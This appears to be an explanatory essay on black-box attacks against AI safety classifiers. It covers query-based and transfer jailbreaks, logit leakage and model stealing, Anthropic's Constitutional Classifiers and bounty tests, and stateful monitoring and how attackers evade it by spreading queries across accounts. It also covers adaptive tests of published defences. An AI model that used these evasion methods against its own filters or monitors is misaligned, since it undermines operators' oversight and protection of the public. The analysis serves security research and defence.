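An attacker learns least when a safety classifier reveals only whether it blocked a query, but that can be enough. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, used only that one bit per query to automatically develop universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had survived thousands of hours of human attacks.

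### Image classifiers behind an interface

Researchers first measured how much limited access hinders attackers by studying image classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks on one ImageNet classifier under three sets of rules. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label and could change each pixel by at most 5% of its range. The last column gives the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price the paper quotes from a commercial image service.

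| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of every label | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

If the attacker can see all the probabilities, the attack tries adding many random noise patterns to the image, checks which ones raise the target label's probability, and averages the results into an estimate of the gradient. Projected gradient descent then works as usual. If only the top label is visible, the attack has to start from an image that already has the target label and move gradually towards the original. To replace the missing probability, it adds noise to each candidate image and counts how often the model still gives the target label, the same counting method as with the review.

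Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found a way to get more information from each label. Their Boundary Attack also starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, then takes small random steps along the edge of the region where it stays wrong, gradually moving towards the original picture. The attack adjusts the step size so that about half of the steps along the edge stay inside the region. The two outcomes are then about equally likely, so each label gives the attacker nearly one bit of information.

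On one ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million model calls per image, while a fast white-box attack needed 7 ordinary calls and 37 gradient computations. The Boundary Attack's final changes to the images were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 calls, the classifier still labeled the picture a Dalmatian, though a person would plainly see a cat. The attack also fooled networks protected by defensive distillation, because it never uses the gradients that distillation hides.

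Later methods needed far fewer queries when scores were available. *Square Attack* (2019), which tries random changes and keeps those that help, outperformed competing attacks even when limited to 200 queries. It also beat projected gradient descent on several models, which suggests that those models had masked gradients.

An attacker can also use the queries to build a copy of the model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the online service MetaMind train a digit classifier that they could query but not inspect. They wrote 100 digits by hand, asked the service to label them, and trained a small network on the answers. They then altered each digit in the direction that most changed their network's answer, had the service label the new images, and trained again. After six rounds they had 6,400 labelled images.

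This substitute model labelled only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. But the researchers had its weights, and 78.72% of the attacks they built on it with the fast gradient sign method also fooled MetaMind. Starting from standard test images instead of handmade ones raised the figure to 84.24%. Attacks built on substitutes trained with 800 queries fooled similar classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The attacks made large changes, up to 30% of each pixel's range, and digits are an easy case because all sevens look much alike.

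The substitute was also a test for gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained one network against small attacks, then attacked it with larger ones. White-box attacks succeeded 10% of the time, while attacks from a substitute succeeded 39%. Training against the larger attacks cut both rates to about 1%. The substitute helped only where a defence had hidden the gradient without making the network harder to fool.

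An attacker can also avoid querying the target by building an attack on another model and hoping it works on the target too. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested this on five ImageNet networks, with changes to the images large enough to be visible. Attacks built on one network made another give a wrong label between 61% and 95% of the time, but produced a specific wrong label only 0% to 4% of the time. Building each attack on four networks at once raised the rate for a specific wrong label on the fifth to between 11% and 46%.

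They then sent such pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they knew nothing about. Of the pictures built on four networks to get a specific label, 76% received labels unrelated to their real content, but only 18% received labels close to the intended one. Jailbreaking a chat model resembles the harder task of getting a specific label, because the attacker wants a usable answer to a particular request, and a nonsense reply is a mistake that doesn't provide one.

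### Attacks built on open-weight chat models

At first, transferring attacks to closed chat models looked easy. Zou and colleagues developed suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on closed models using 388 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of several suffixes worked.

| Closed model | No attack | Best suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any suffix |
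|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The figures for PaLM 2 slightly overstate the attack's success, because the researchers took eight replies per prompt from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. The gap between 86.6% and 2.1% is still too large to come from the number of tries.

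Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. They also found that after about half of the 500 search steps, the suffix kept improving on the open models but began to do worse on the closed ones, perhaps because it had become too specific to the open models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, support the first explanation. They found that an attack transfers better when it works strongly on the source model and when the two models represent text internally in similar ways. They also made a source model more useful for developing attacks by training it on the target's answers to harmless questions. This repeats the digit experiment with a chat model in place of the classifier. Refusing harmful requests doesn't protect a company from this, because the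 training uses only harmless answers, which the company sells.

Without such training, attacks have mostly transferred poorly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks developed on open models do not reliably work on proprietary ones. It argues that a suffix works by drawing the source model's attention away from the words that reveal the request as harmful, but another model weighs those words differently, so it still attends to them and refuses.

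*TAO-Attack* (2026) improved on the search of Zou and colleagues but still built its suffix on Vicuna. It succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models were low, though higher than those of earlier methods. None of these was a leading model by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work against current ones.

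*JailBound* (2026), from November, covers more models. Its attacks, built on Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, worked on most other open-weight models between about 24% and 57% of the time. Success rates were lowest on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, with Google's Gemini models in between. The attacks worked only modestly better on other Qwen2.5 models (35.5% to 56.5%) than on Meta's Llama models (24.0% to 50.2%).

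Transfer may also depend on which model is stronger. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that attacks found on stronger open models often worked on weaker ones, while attacks found on weaker models often failed on the strongest. If this also holds for closed models, attacks found on open models may often fail on the best closed ones, which are some months ahead of the best open ones.

Even a low transfer rate is useful to an attacker with many attacks to try. But attacks built on the same source model probably fail together, and the company sees another suspicious request each time one fails.

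### Querying the closed model directly

The other route is to attack the closed model directly and learn from its replies. Current methods need few queries to do this. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports the average number of calls per successful jailbreak on a standard set of harmful requests as 35.3 for PAIR, 26.4 for TAP (a related method that drops unpromising lines of attack early), and 7.9 for the paper's own method. These counts include calls to the attacking model.

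Attacks that use a language model to rewrite prompts need far fewer queries than the millions used to attack an image, even though a chat model returns no scores either. They need fewer because the new prompt doesn't have to stay close to the old one, and because the attacking model has already learned how people phrase requests, so it starts with sensible guesses instead of random noise. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that these methods still waste many queries because they rewrite a prompt without identifying which of its words caused the refusal.

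Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a number on what the replies are worth. By their estimate, the queries an attacker needs are roughly

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about whether an attack works. For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 6.6. The attacker then needs about 660 queries if each reply reveals a hundredth of a bit, or about 66 if each reveals a tenth.

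One study tested how much extra information helps attackers, using seven models and three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extracting an operator's hidden instructions, and recovering text that a model had been made to forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries. Adding the scores behind each token cut that to about a hundred, and adding the model's written-out reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Attackers who kept paraphrasing the request without using the replies gained almost nothing from the extra information.

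Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict lower limit, but it can't hold in every case. A reply that settled the question would leak one bit and make a single query enough, whatever ε is. The formula works better as an approximation for replies that leak little. The absolute counts are also doubtful, since PAIR needs only about 35 calls in the other study, without any scores. The only OpenAI model in the test was the small GPT-4o mini, and a jailbreak counted as a success whenever a moderation filter flagged the reply. The tenfold saving from scores is more believable than the starting figure of a thousand queries.

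Price hardly matters for an attack that needs a few dozen queries, but price and rate limits both matter for methods that need hundreds of thousands. Rate limits cap how many queries a customer may send in a given time. At one query per second, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million calls would take about two weeks.

Randomness is a bigger problem, because chat models usually pick each token partly by chance, so one success or failure is weak evidence about a prompt. If one wording works 10% of the time and another 20%, the attacker needs about 200 replies to each to be reasonably sure which is better. Someone with the weights can directly compare how probable the desired reply is under each wording, without sampling replies.

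Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found that even the scores OpenAI's interface returned varied slightly between identical queries, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

A company can also replace a closed model or its hidden instructions without notice, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. If a prompt stops working, the attacker can't easily tell whether the model changed or the earlier success was luck. A long series of refused requests may also get the attacker's account banned.

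### How interfaces came to reveal less

Scores save an attacker many queries, which gives companies a reason to hide them. Companies gained another reason in 2024, when two teams independently showed that scores also leak facts about the model itself.

A language model's last step turns a short list of h internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, by multiplying the list by a fixed table of weights W:

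z = W · g

Here g is the list of internal numbers and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of only h basic patterns.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden size h of 2. Two prompts give the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3). A third gives (2, 3, 7, 11), which is twice the first plus three times the second. If every further prompt also gives a mixture of the first two, h must be 2. With a real model, an attacker collects lists of scores until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists is h.

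With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered details of its models' internals through the customer interface, as described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interface showed scores for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these features, the researchers reconstructed the full list of scores. For under $20 they recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates. They learned that the models' hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI confirmed. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, but they didn't publish those dimensions, at OpenAI's request.

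Finlayson and colleagues estimated the embedding size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and put the cost of doing so at under $1,000. They measured about 4,600 dimensions but guessed that the true size was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would only push the estimate up.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining two options that together returned scores for the words of the prompt as well as the answer. Such restrictions make the attack harder but don't prevent it. Carlini and colleagues could still reconstruct the scores when the interface returned no probabilities, as long as customers could adjust tokens, but each score then took 3.7 queries instead of 0.25.

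Neither team came close to stealing a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer and no immediate practical use for that layer. An attacker who wants a jailbreak is probably hindered more by losing convenient access to scores than by not knowing the last layer.

Hiding scores hurts honest customers too. Some adjust scores to block unwanted words or control an answer's format. Finlayson and colleagues also showed that customers could use scores to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the scores change but remain mixtures of the same basic patterns, the company has probably altered its hidden instructions or retrained part of the model. If the patterns themselves change, it has retrained the model more thoroughly. They thought these benefits outweighed the harm and advised companies against closing the leak.

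Some interfaces still return a few scores, and even those can reveal more than the answer does. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained small classifiers on the top 20 scores and predicted, better than chance, facts about the input that the user's question hadn't asked about. As few as 100 examples were enough.

### Retraining the refusals away

With an open-weight model, an attacker has everything that an interface would hide, and can also continue training the model, which is more useful than having its gradient. Training on examples that reward answering weakens the model's refusals while preserving most of its knowledge. Jain and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker does not need a clever prompt. Defences against prompts therefore cannot stop someone who can change the model.

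The contest over jailbreaks matters most for closed models, because their users can change only the prompt, which makes the models' refusals and filters worth attacking and defending. Attacks on open-weight models are still relevant, because they show how a type of defence behaves under the best possible attack and let attackers practise.

Prompt injection is different because the victim doesn't want to remove the assistant's safeguards, and the attacker can't retrain a copy that runs on someone else's computer. But if the assistant uses an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same weights and use their gradients to refine the hidden instructions before sending them. Resistance to hostile text therefore matters at least as much for an open-weight assistant as for a closed one.

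## What can the operator of a closed model do that a publisher of open weights cannot?

Once people download an open-weight model, its publisher can't see what they ask, fix their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards. The operator of a closed model handles every request on its own machines, so it can check requests and answers, keep parts of the system secret, look for patterns across many queries, close accounts and change its filters at any time. These measures make attacks harder, but most of them also inconvenience honest customers.

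### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the filters that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. One safety classifier checks the user's message and another checks the answer. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which subjects are allowed. The rules for chemical weapons, for instance, allow high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turned the rules into classifiers in four steps:

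1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category in the rules, and answers to them.
2. Programs varied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new jailbreaks.
3. The researchers added a large pool of ordinary requests and answers, to teach the classifiers what to let through.
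4. They trained two language models on all of this to tell harmful text from harmless text.

Because a model writes the examples, the operator can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new training data.

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimises

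λ · L_next + Σₜ L_BCE( y, p(harmful | first t tokens) )

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate p moves away from y. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The researchers kept it, with weight λ, to keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

They first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. Through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, they invited outsiders to attack it and described its design to them. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total and sent in 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten questions in even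 half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by drawing out very long answers that scored points by their length. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it useless as a product.

A second version of the classifiers used smaller models, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, though the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to rule out chance, and the system needed 23.7% more computing. This version covered only chemical weapons. One built by the same method from rules for all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

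The 4.4% comes from a static test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also describes an adaptive one, a public challenge that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

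These attackers had two advantages over real ones. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against attacks that worked. But a well-funded group might spend far more time than any of these volunteers and would have no reason to report its success.

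### Cheaper filters that see the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the pair of classifiers. Attackers could break a request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or get the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such tricks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of very hard science questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This difference suggests that someone could find a trick that harms the answers less.

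Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. Used alone, it needed 50% more computation than the old pair. To reduce this, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checked all traffic and passed about a tenth to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier never refuses a request itself, so its false positives use a little extra computation but don't affect the user.

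The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. For one open-weight model, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score.

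Training the probe required a different loss. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. The earlier formula demands a probability of 1 for that paragraph in one case and 0 in the other, so training settles near one half. The probe's loss therefore gives each position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is 1. A position with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless at almost no penalty.

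The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted a weakness as high-risk when a single jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
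| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. Its refusal rate over a month of live traffic was 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in 2025, though the two rates come from different traffic and different Claude models.

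The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were as weak as the first, they would have found about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing. Paid testers had not found one in the preceding version either, but experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

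### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the system blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. In the following invented example, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Block requests that score above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
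|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| 50 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 15 more harmful requests, and about 630 honest people lose an answer for each request stopped. Lowering it to 20 stops four more, and about 22,500 honest people lose an answer for each. Even the strictest setting misses one harmful request. The operator might accept that setting if a single harmful answer could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it could only help someone write a rude letter.

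Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than ever before in Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026 and suspended within days under a US government order. A wide margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many of them get a request only slightly past the filter, where requests are probably still harmless.

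The same safeguards also block some requests from honest customers. In explaining them, Anthropic divides security work into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Fable 5 is meant to block penetration testing, an everyday part of the profession in which a specialist attacks a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. It also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as requests to find software flaws that other available models can find.

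The operator of a closed model can improve its classifier after launch so that it intervenes less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. By August, interventions on biology questions had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many it missed.

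### Weaker models and vetted customers

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing. That model was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity in June and Opus 5 for biology in August. Honest customers find a somewhat worse answer less annoying than none, so the operator can set a wider safety margin for the classifier. The fallback also limits an attacker to what the weaker model can provide. This works as long as that model lacks the dangerous ability, which the operator has to check again after every upgrade to it. Anthropic also notifies users when a request is blocked, so an attacker still learns which requests triggered the filter.

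Some customers need the abilities that the filter blocks. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It also gives verified life scientists access to several models with looser biology filters. Applicants have to prove who they are, which may be harder for small laboratories and independent researchers than for large companies. An attacker has to steal or fake a verified identity, which is harder than opening an ordinary account.

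A publisher of open weights could also check people before letting them download a model, but once one of them shared the file, the publisher could no longer control who had it. An operator can withdraw access from an individual customer.

### Repairs and paid reports

The June 2026 order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. By 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The biology rules took several weeks to rewrite. For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but properly retraining a classifier seems to take weeks.

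An operator has to learn of a weakness before repairing it, and one way is to pay for reports. The 2025 prototype test cost Anthropic $95,000 in payments, which is little for a company of its size, and did not affect ordinary customers. Anthropic opened another programme on HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The terms of the reward limit what such programmes find. Sharma and colleagues noted that their testers earned the reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything more powerful. Publishers of open weights can also pay for reports, but can use them only to improve the next model.

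### Watching for a series of queries

The filters described so far mostly judge one conversation at a time. Attacks that learn from a model's replies need many queries, so image researchers tried to detect the whole series. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, observed that such attacks keep sending slightly different versions of one picture. Their detector stores each account's recent queries. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. For each new query, the detector averages the distance from its list to the 50 closest earlier ones, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

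The Boundary Attack, which needs only labels, still succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 images but set off an average of 288 alarms per picture. If the service closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs hundreds of accounts to alter one picture. Chen and colleagues then designed attacks that disguised each query, and the best succeeded 76% of the time with 97 alarms. An attacker who knew exactly when an alarm was coming could avoid it by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the old queries out of the store, but this would raise the cost of one altered picture from about $20 to about $1,500.

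The method can't detect an attack built on another model, and it fails if the attacker gets the weights. It also requires the similarity network to stay secret. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker would learn only about 5.6 bits of information about that network from each closed account, and expected that learning enough would take thousands of accounts.

They were too optimistic. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four such detectors, including this one. Their attacks used rejections to estimate how different two queries had to be to get through, then kept queries just that far apart. Against the best defences, the success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. Feng and colleagues also pointed out that fake accounts are cheap. Some later detectors therefore compare queries across all customers and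 reject similar ones without closing accounts, but attacks defeated those too.

An operator can make the similarity test stricter, but honest customers also send similar pictures. A security camera, for example, produces thousands of nearly identical frames. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false positive rate.

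Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use a second clue to tell attacks from ordinary camera footage. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's confidence follows a pattern over time that the researchers do not expect in such footage. Their detector first picks out similar queries, using a secret random element to make the test harder to fool, and then looks for this pattern. They reported catching every attack, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. Their detector also withstood the method of Feng and colleagues, but that method was designed for earlier detectors, and an attacker might learn to disguise the confidence pattern too. A 6% false positive rate is far too high for closing accounts, though an operator might accept it for choosing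 which accounts to examine more closely.

### What a flagged query costs

Researchers used to measure attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that a query that triggers a filter costs the attacker much more than one that doesn't, because it can lead to a ban. They proposed the measure

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

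where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, and c₀ and c_flagged are the costs per query. In the existing attacks they tested, at least half of the queries were flagged. They designed quieter versions and tried one on a commercial detector of indecent images. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The quieter one needed 311, of which 79 were flagged.

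If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, a new account costs $7 and a query costs a tenth of a cent, each flagged query costs the attacker about $1. The original attack then costs about $172. The quieter one costs about $79 because it is flagged less often, even though it sends more queries. The researchers estimate that the attacks would need about 25 and 12 accounts, respectively.

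Attacks that trigger fewer flags have limits too. For some kinds of change to the image, the stealthiest versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

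The same arithmetic applies to chat models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack by Davies and colleagues had beaten classifiers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The attack relies only on whether the filter blocked each query. It took 800,000 queries against OpenAI's classifier and 660,000 against Anthropic's, all from accounts exempt from bans. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so price would not have stopped the attack, but bans might have. If the filter had flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries and Anthropic had closed each account after seven flags, the attacker would have needed more than 900 accounts. If it had flagged half, the attacker would have needed about 47,000.

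The institute concluded that improving a classifier that checks one exchange at a time may not be enough, and advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic. Both companies have since developed countermeasures. Repeated flags are a simpler signal than similarity between queries, and an attacker who learns from a filter's mistakes can hardly avoid triggering it. But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so the operator has to link those accounts without punishing honest customers who resemble them. The operator also has to keep queries for longer, which reduces customers' privacy.

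Monitoring works best while someone is still developing a jailbreak. A finished universal jailbreak may need only one query per question, and people can share it. The operator then has to rely on finding out about it and repairing the filter.

### What secrecy is worth

Most of these measures work better if the attacker can't see the classifiers. Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness only an aspiration and would judge defences in a grey-box setting. Anthropic's tests used such a setting, where the paid testers of the prototype knew the system's design but not its weights. The results partly support Jain and colleagues, since thousands of hours of grey-box attacks produced one universal jailbreak in the 2025 challenge. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can do much better, as the AI agents in *Claudini* did against OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier.

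The older view in computer security is that secrecy delays attackers but does not make a system safe. Work on images also supports this view. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that attackers broke image detectors whose weights were secret. A safety classifier only partly meets the two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a good secret. The operator can replace it fairly easily, by retraining it in weeks without changing the main model. But an attacker can find a way past it by sending queries, as the institute's attack did with two secret classifiers.

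Both views fit the evidence if the time gained by secrecy is useful to the operator. Secrecy forces the attacker to send hundreds of thousands of queries to the operator's machines, where the operator can notice them, close the accounts and change the filter before the attack is ready. An operator that doesn't monitor its traffic gains only a delay. If someone steals the classifier's weights, the attacker can do this work on a private computer, and the first query the operator sees may be the finished jailbreak.

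## How do published defences for language models fare when the attacker adapts?

Anthropic paid people to attack its classifiers for thousands of hours, but most published defences for language models have had a much easier test. Their designers ran a fixed list of known attacks, or an automated search not adjusted to the defence, and reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Several teams have since tried harder to break these defences, and most of the reported protection disappeared.

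### Early warnings

In October 2023, Schwinn and colleagues warned that researchers working on language models were about to repeat the faulty tests used on defences for image models. They demonstrated the problem on the defence in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, published about a month after the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues. This defence has a second model check every possible stretch of a prompt, and refuses the prompt if the second model flags any stretch as harmful. If an attacker adds gibberish to a harmful request, the original request is still one of those stretches, so the defence catches such attacks at least as often as the second model recognises plain harmful requests.

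That guarantee applies only when the prompt contains a plainly harmful request. Schwinn and colleagues reworded one so vaguely that it looked innocent, then searched for a suffix that still drew out the harmful answer. The checking model flagged neither part. They showed only one example, but it was enough to show that the threat model was too narrow, even though the proof was sound.

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues reported a larger test in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which set experienced testers against four defences. The testers used an ordinary chat window and could talk to the model over several turns, without access to its weights. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, each spending at most 30 minutes on it. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, two of which used the weights, and counted the requests that at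 least one of the six got the model to answer.

| Defence | How it works | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the model's internal signals when it starts on a harmful answer | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | Trains against changes to those internal signals | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
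| Cygnet (closed model) | Related to circuit breakers | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Cygnet was the safest of the four against automated attacks, according to its developers' figures, but people jailbroke it more often than the model with circuit breakers. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one turn.

Li and colleagues caution against reading the table as a direct comparison of people and programs. The programs had a single turn and default settings, while the people had several turns, could try again, and cost far more. The table does show that a low score against automated attacks was a poor guide to what a patient person could do.

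Prompt injection defences did no better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues attacked eight published defences against instructions hidden in outside data and got past each one more than half the time.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team drawn largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the broadest test of this kind. They chose twelve defences that work in four different ways, and picked for each the attacks they thought most likely to succeed:

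- **Gradient search.** They used the token search of Zou and colleagues, on one defence only.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model sends a text, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. After many such sessions, training adjusts its weights towards whatever scored well. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
- **Evolutionary search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, a second model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of the best. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
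- **People.** The contest with over 500 participants set 40 challenges, in which entrants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions after each attempt. The shortest successful text for a challenge earned $200.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated office where an assistant handles mail, calendars and chat, and some of the text it reads contains planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues used 80 of its scenarios for the search.

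### Why each kind of defence failed

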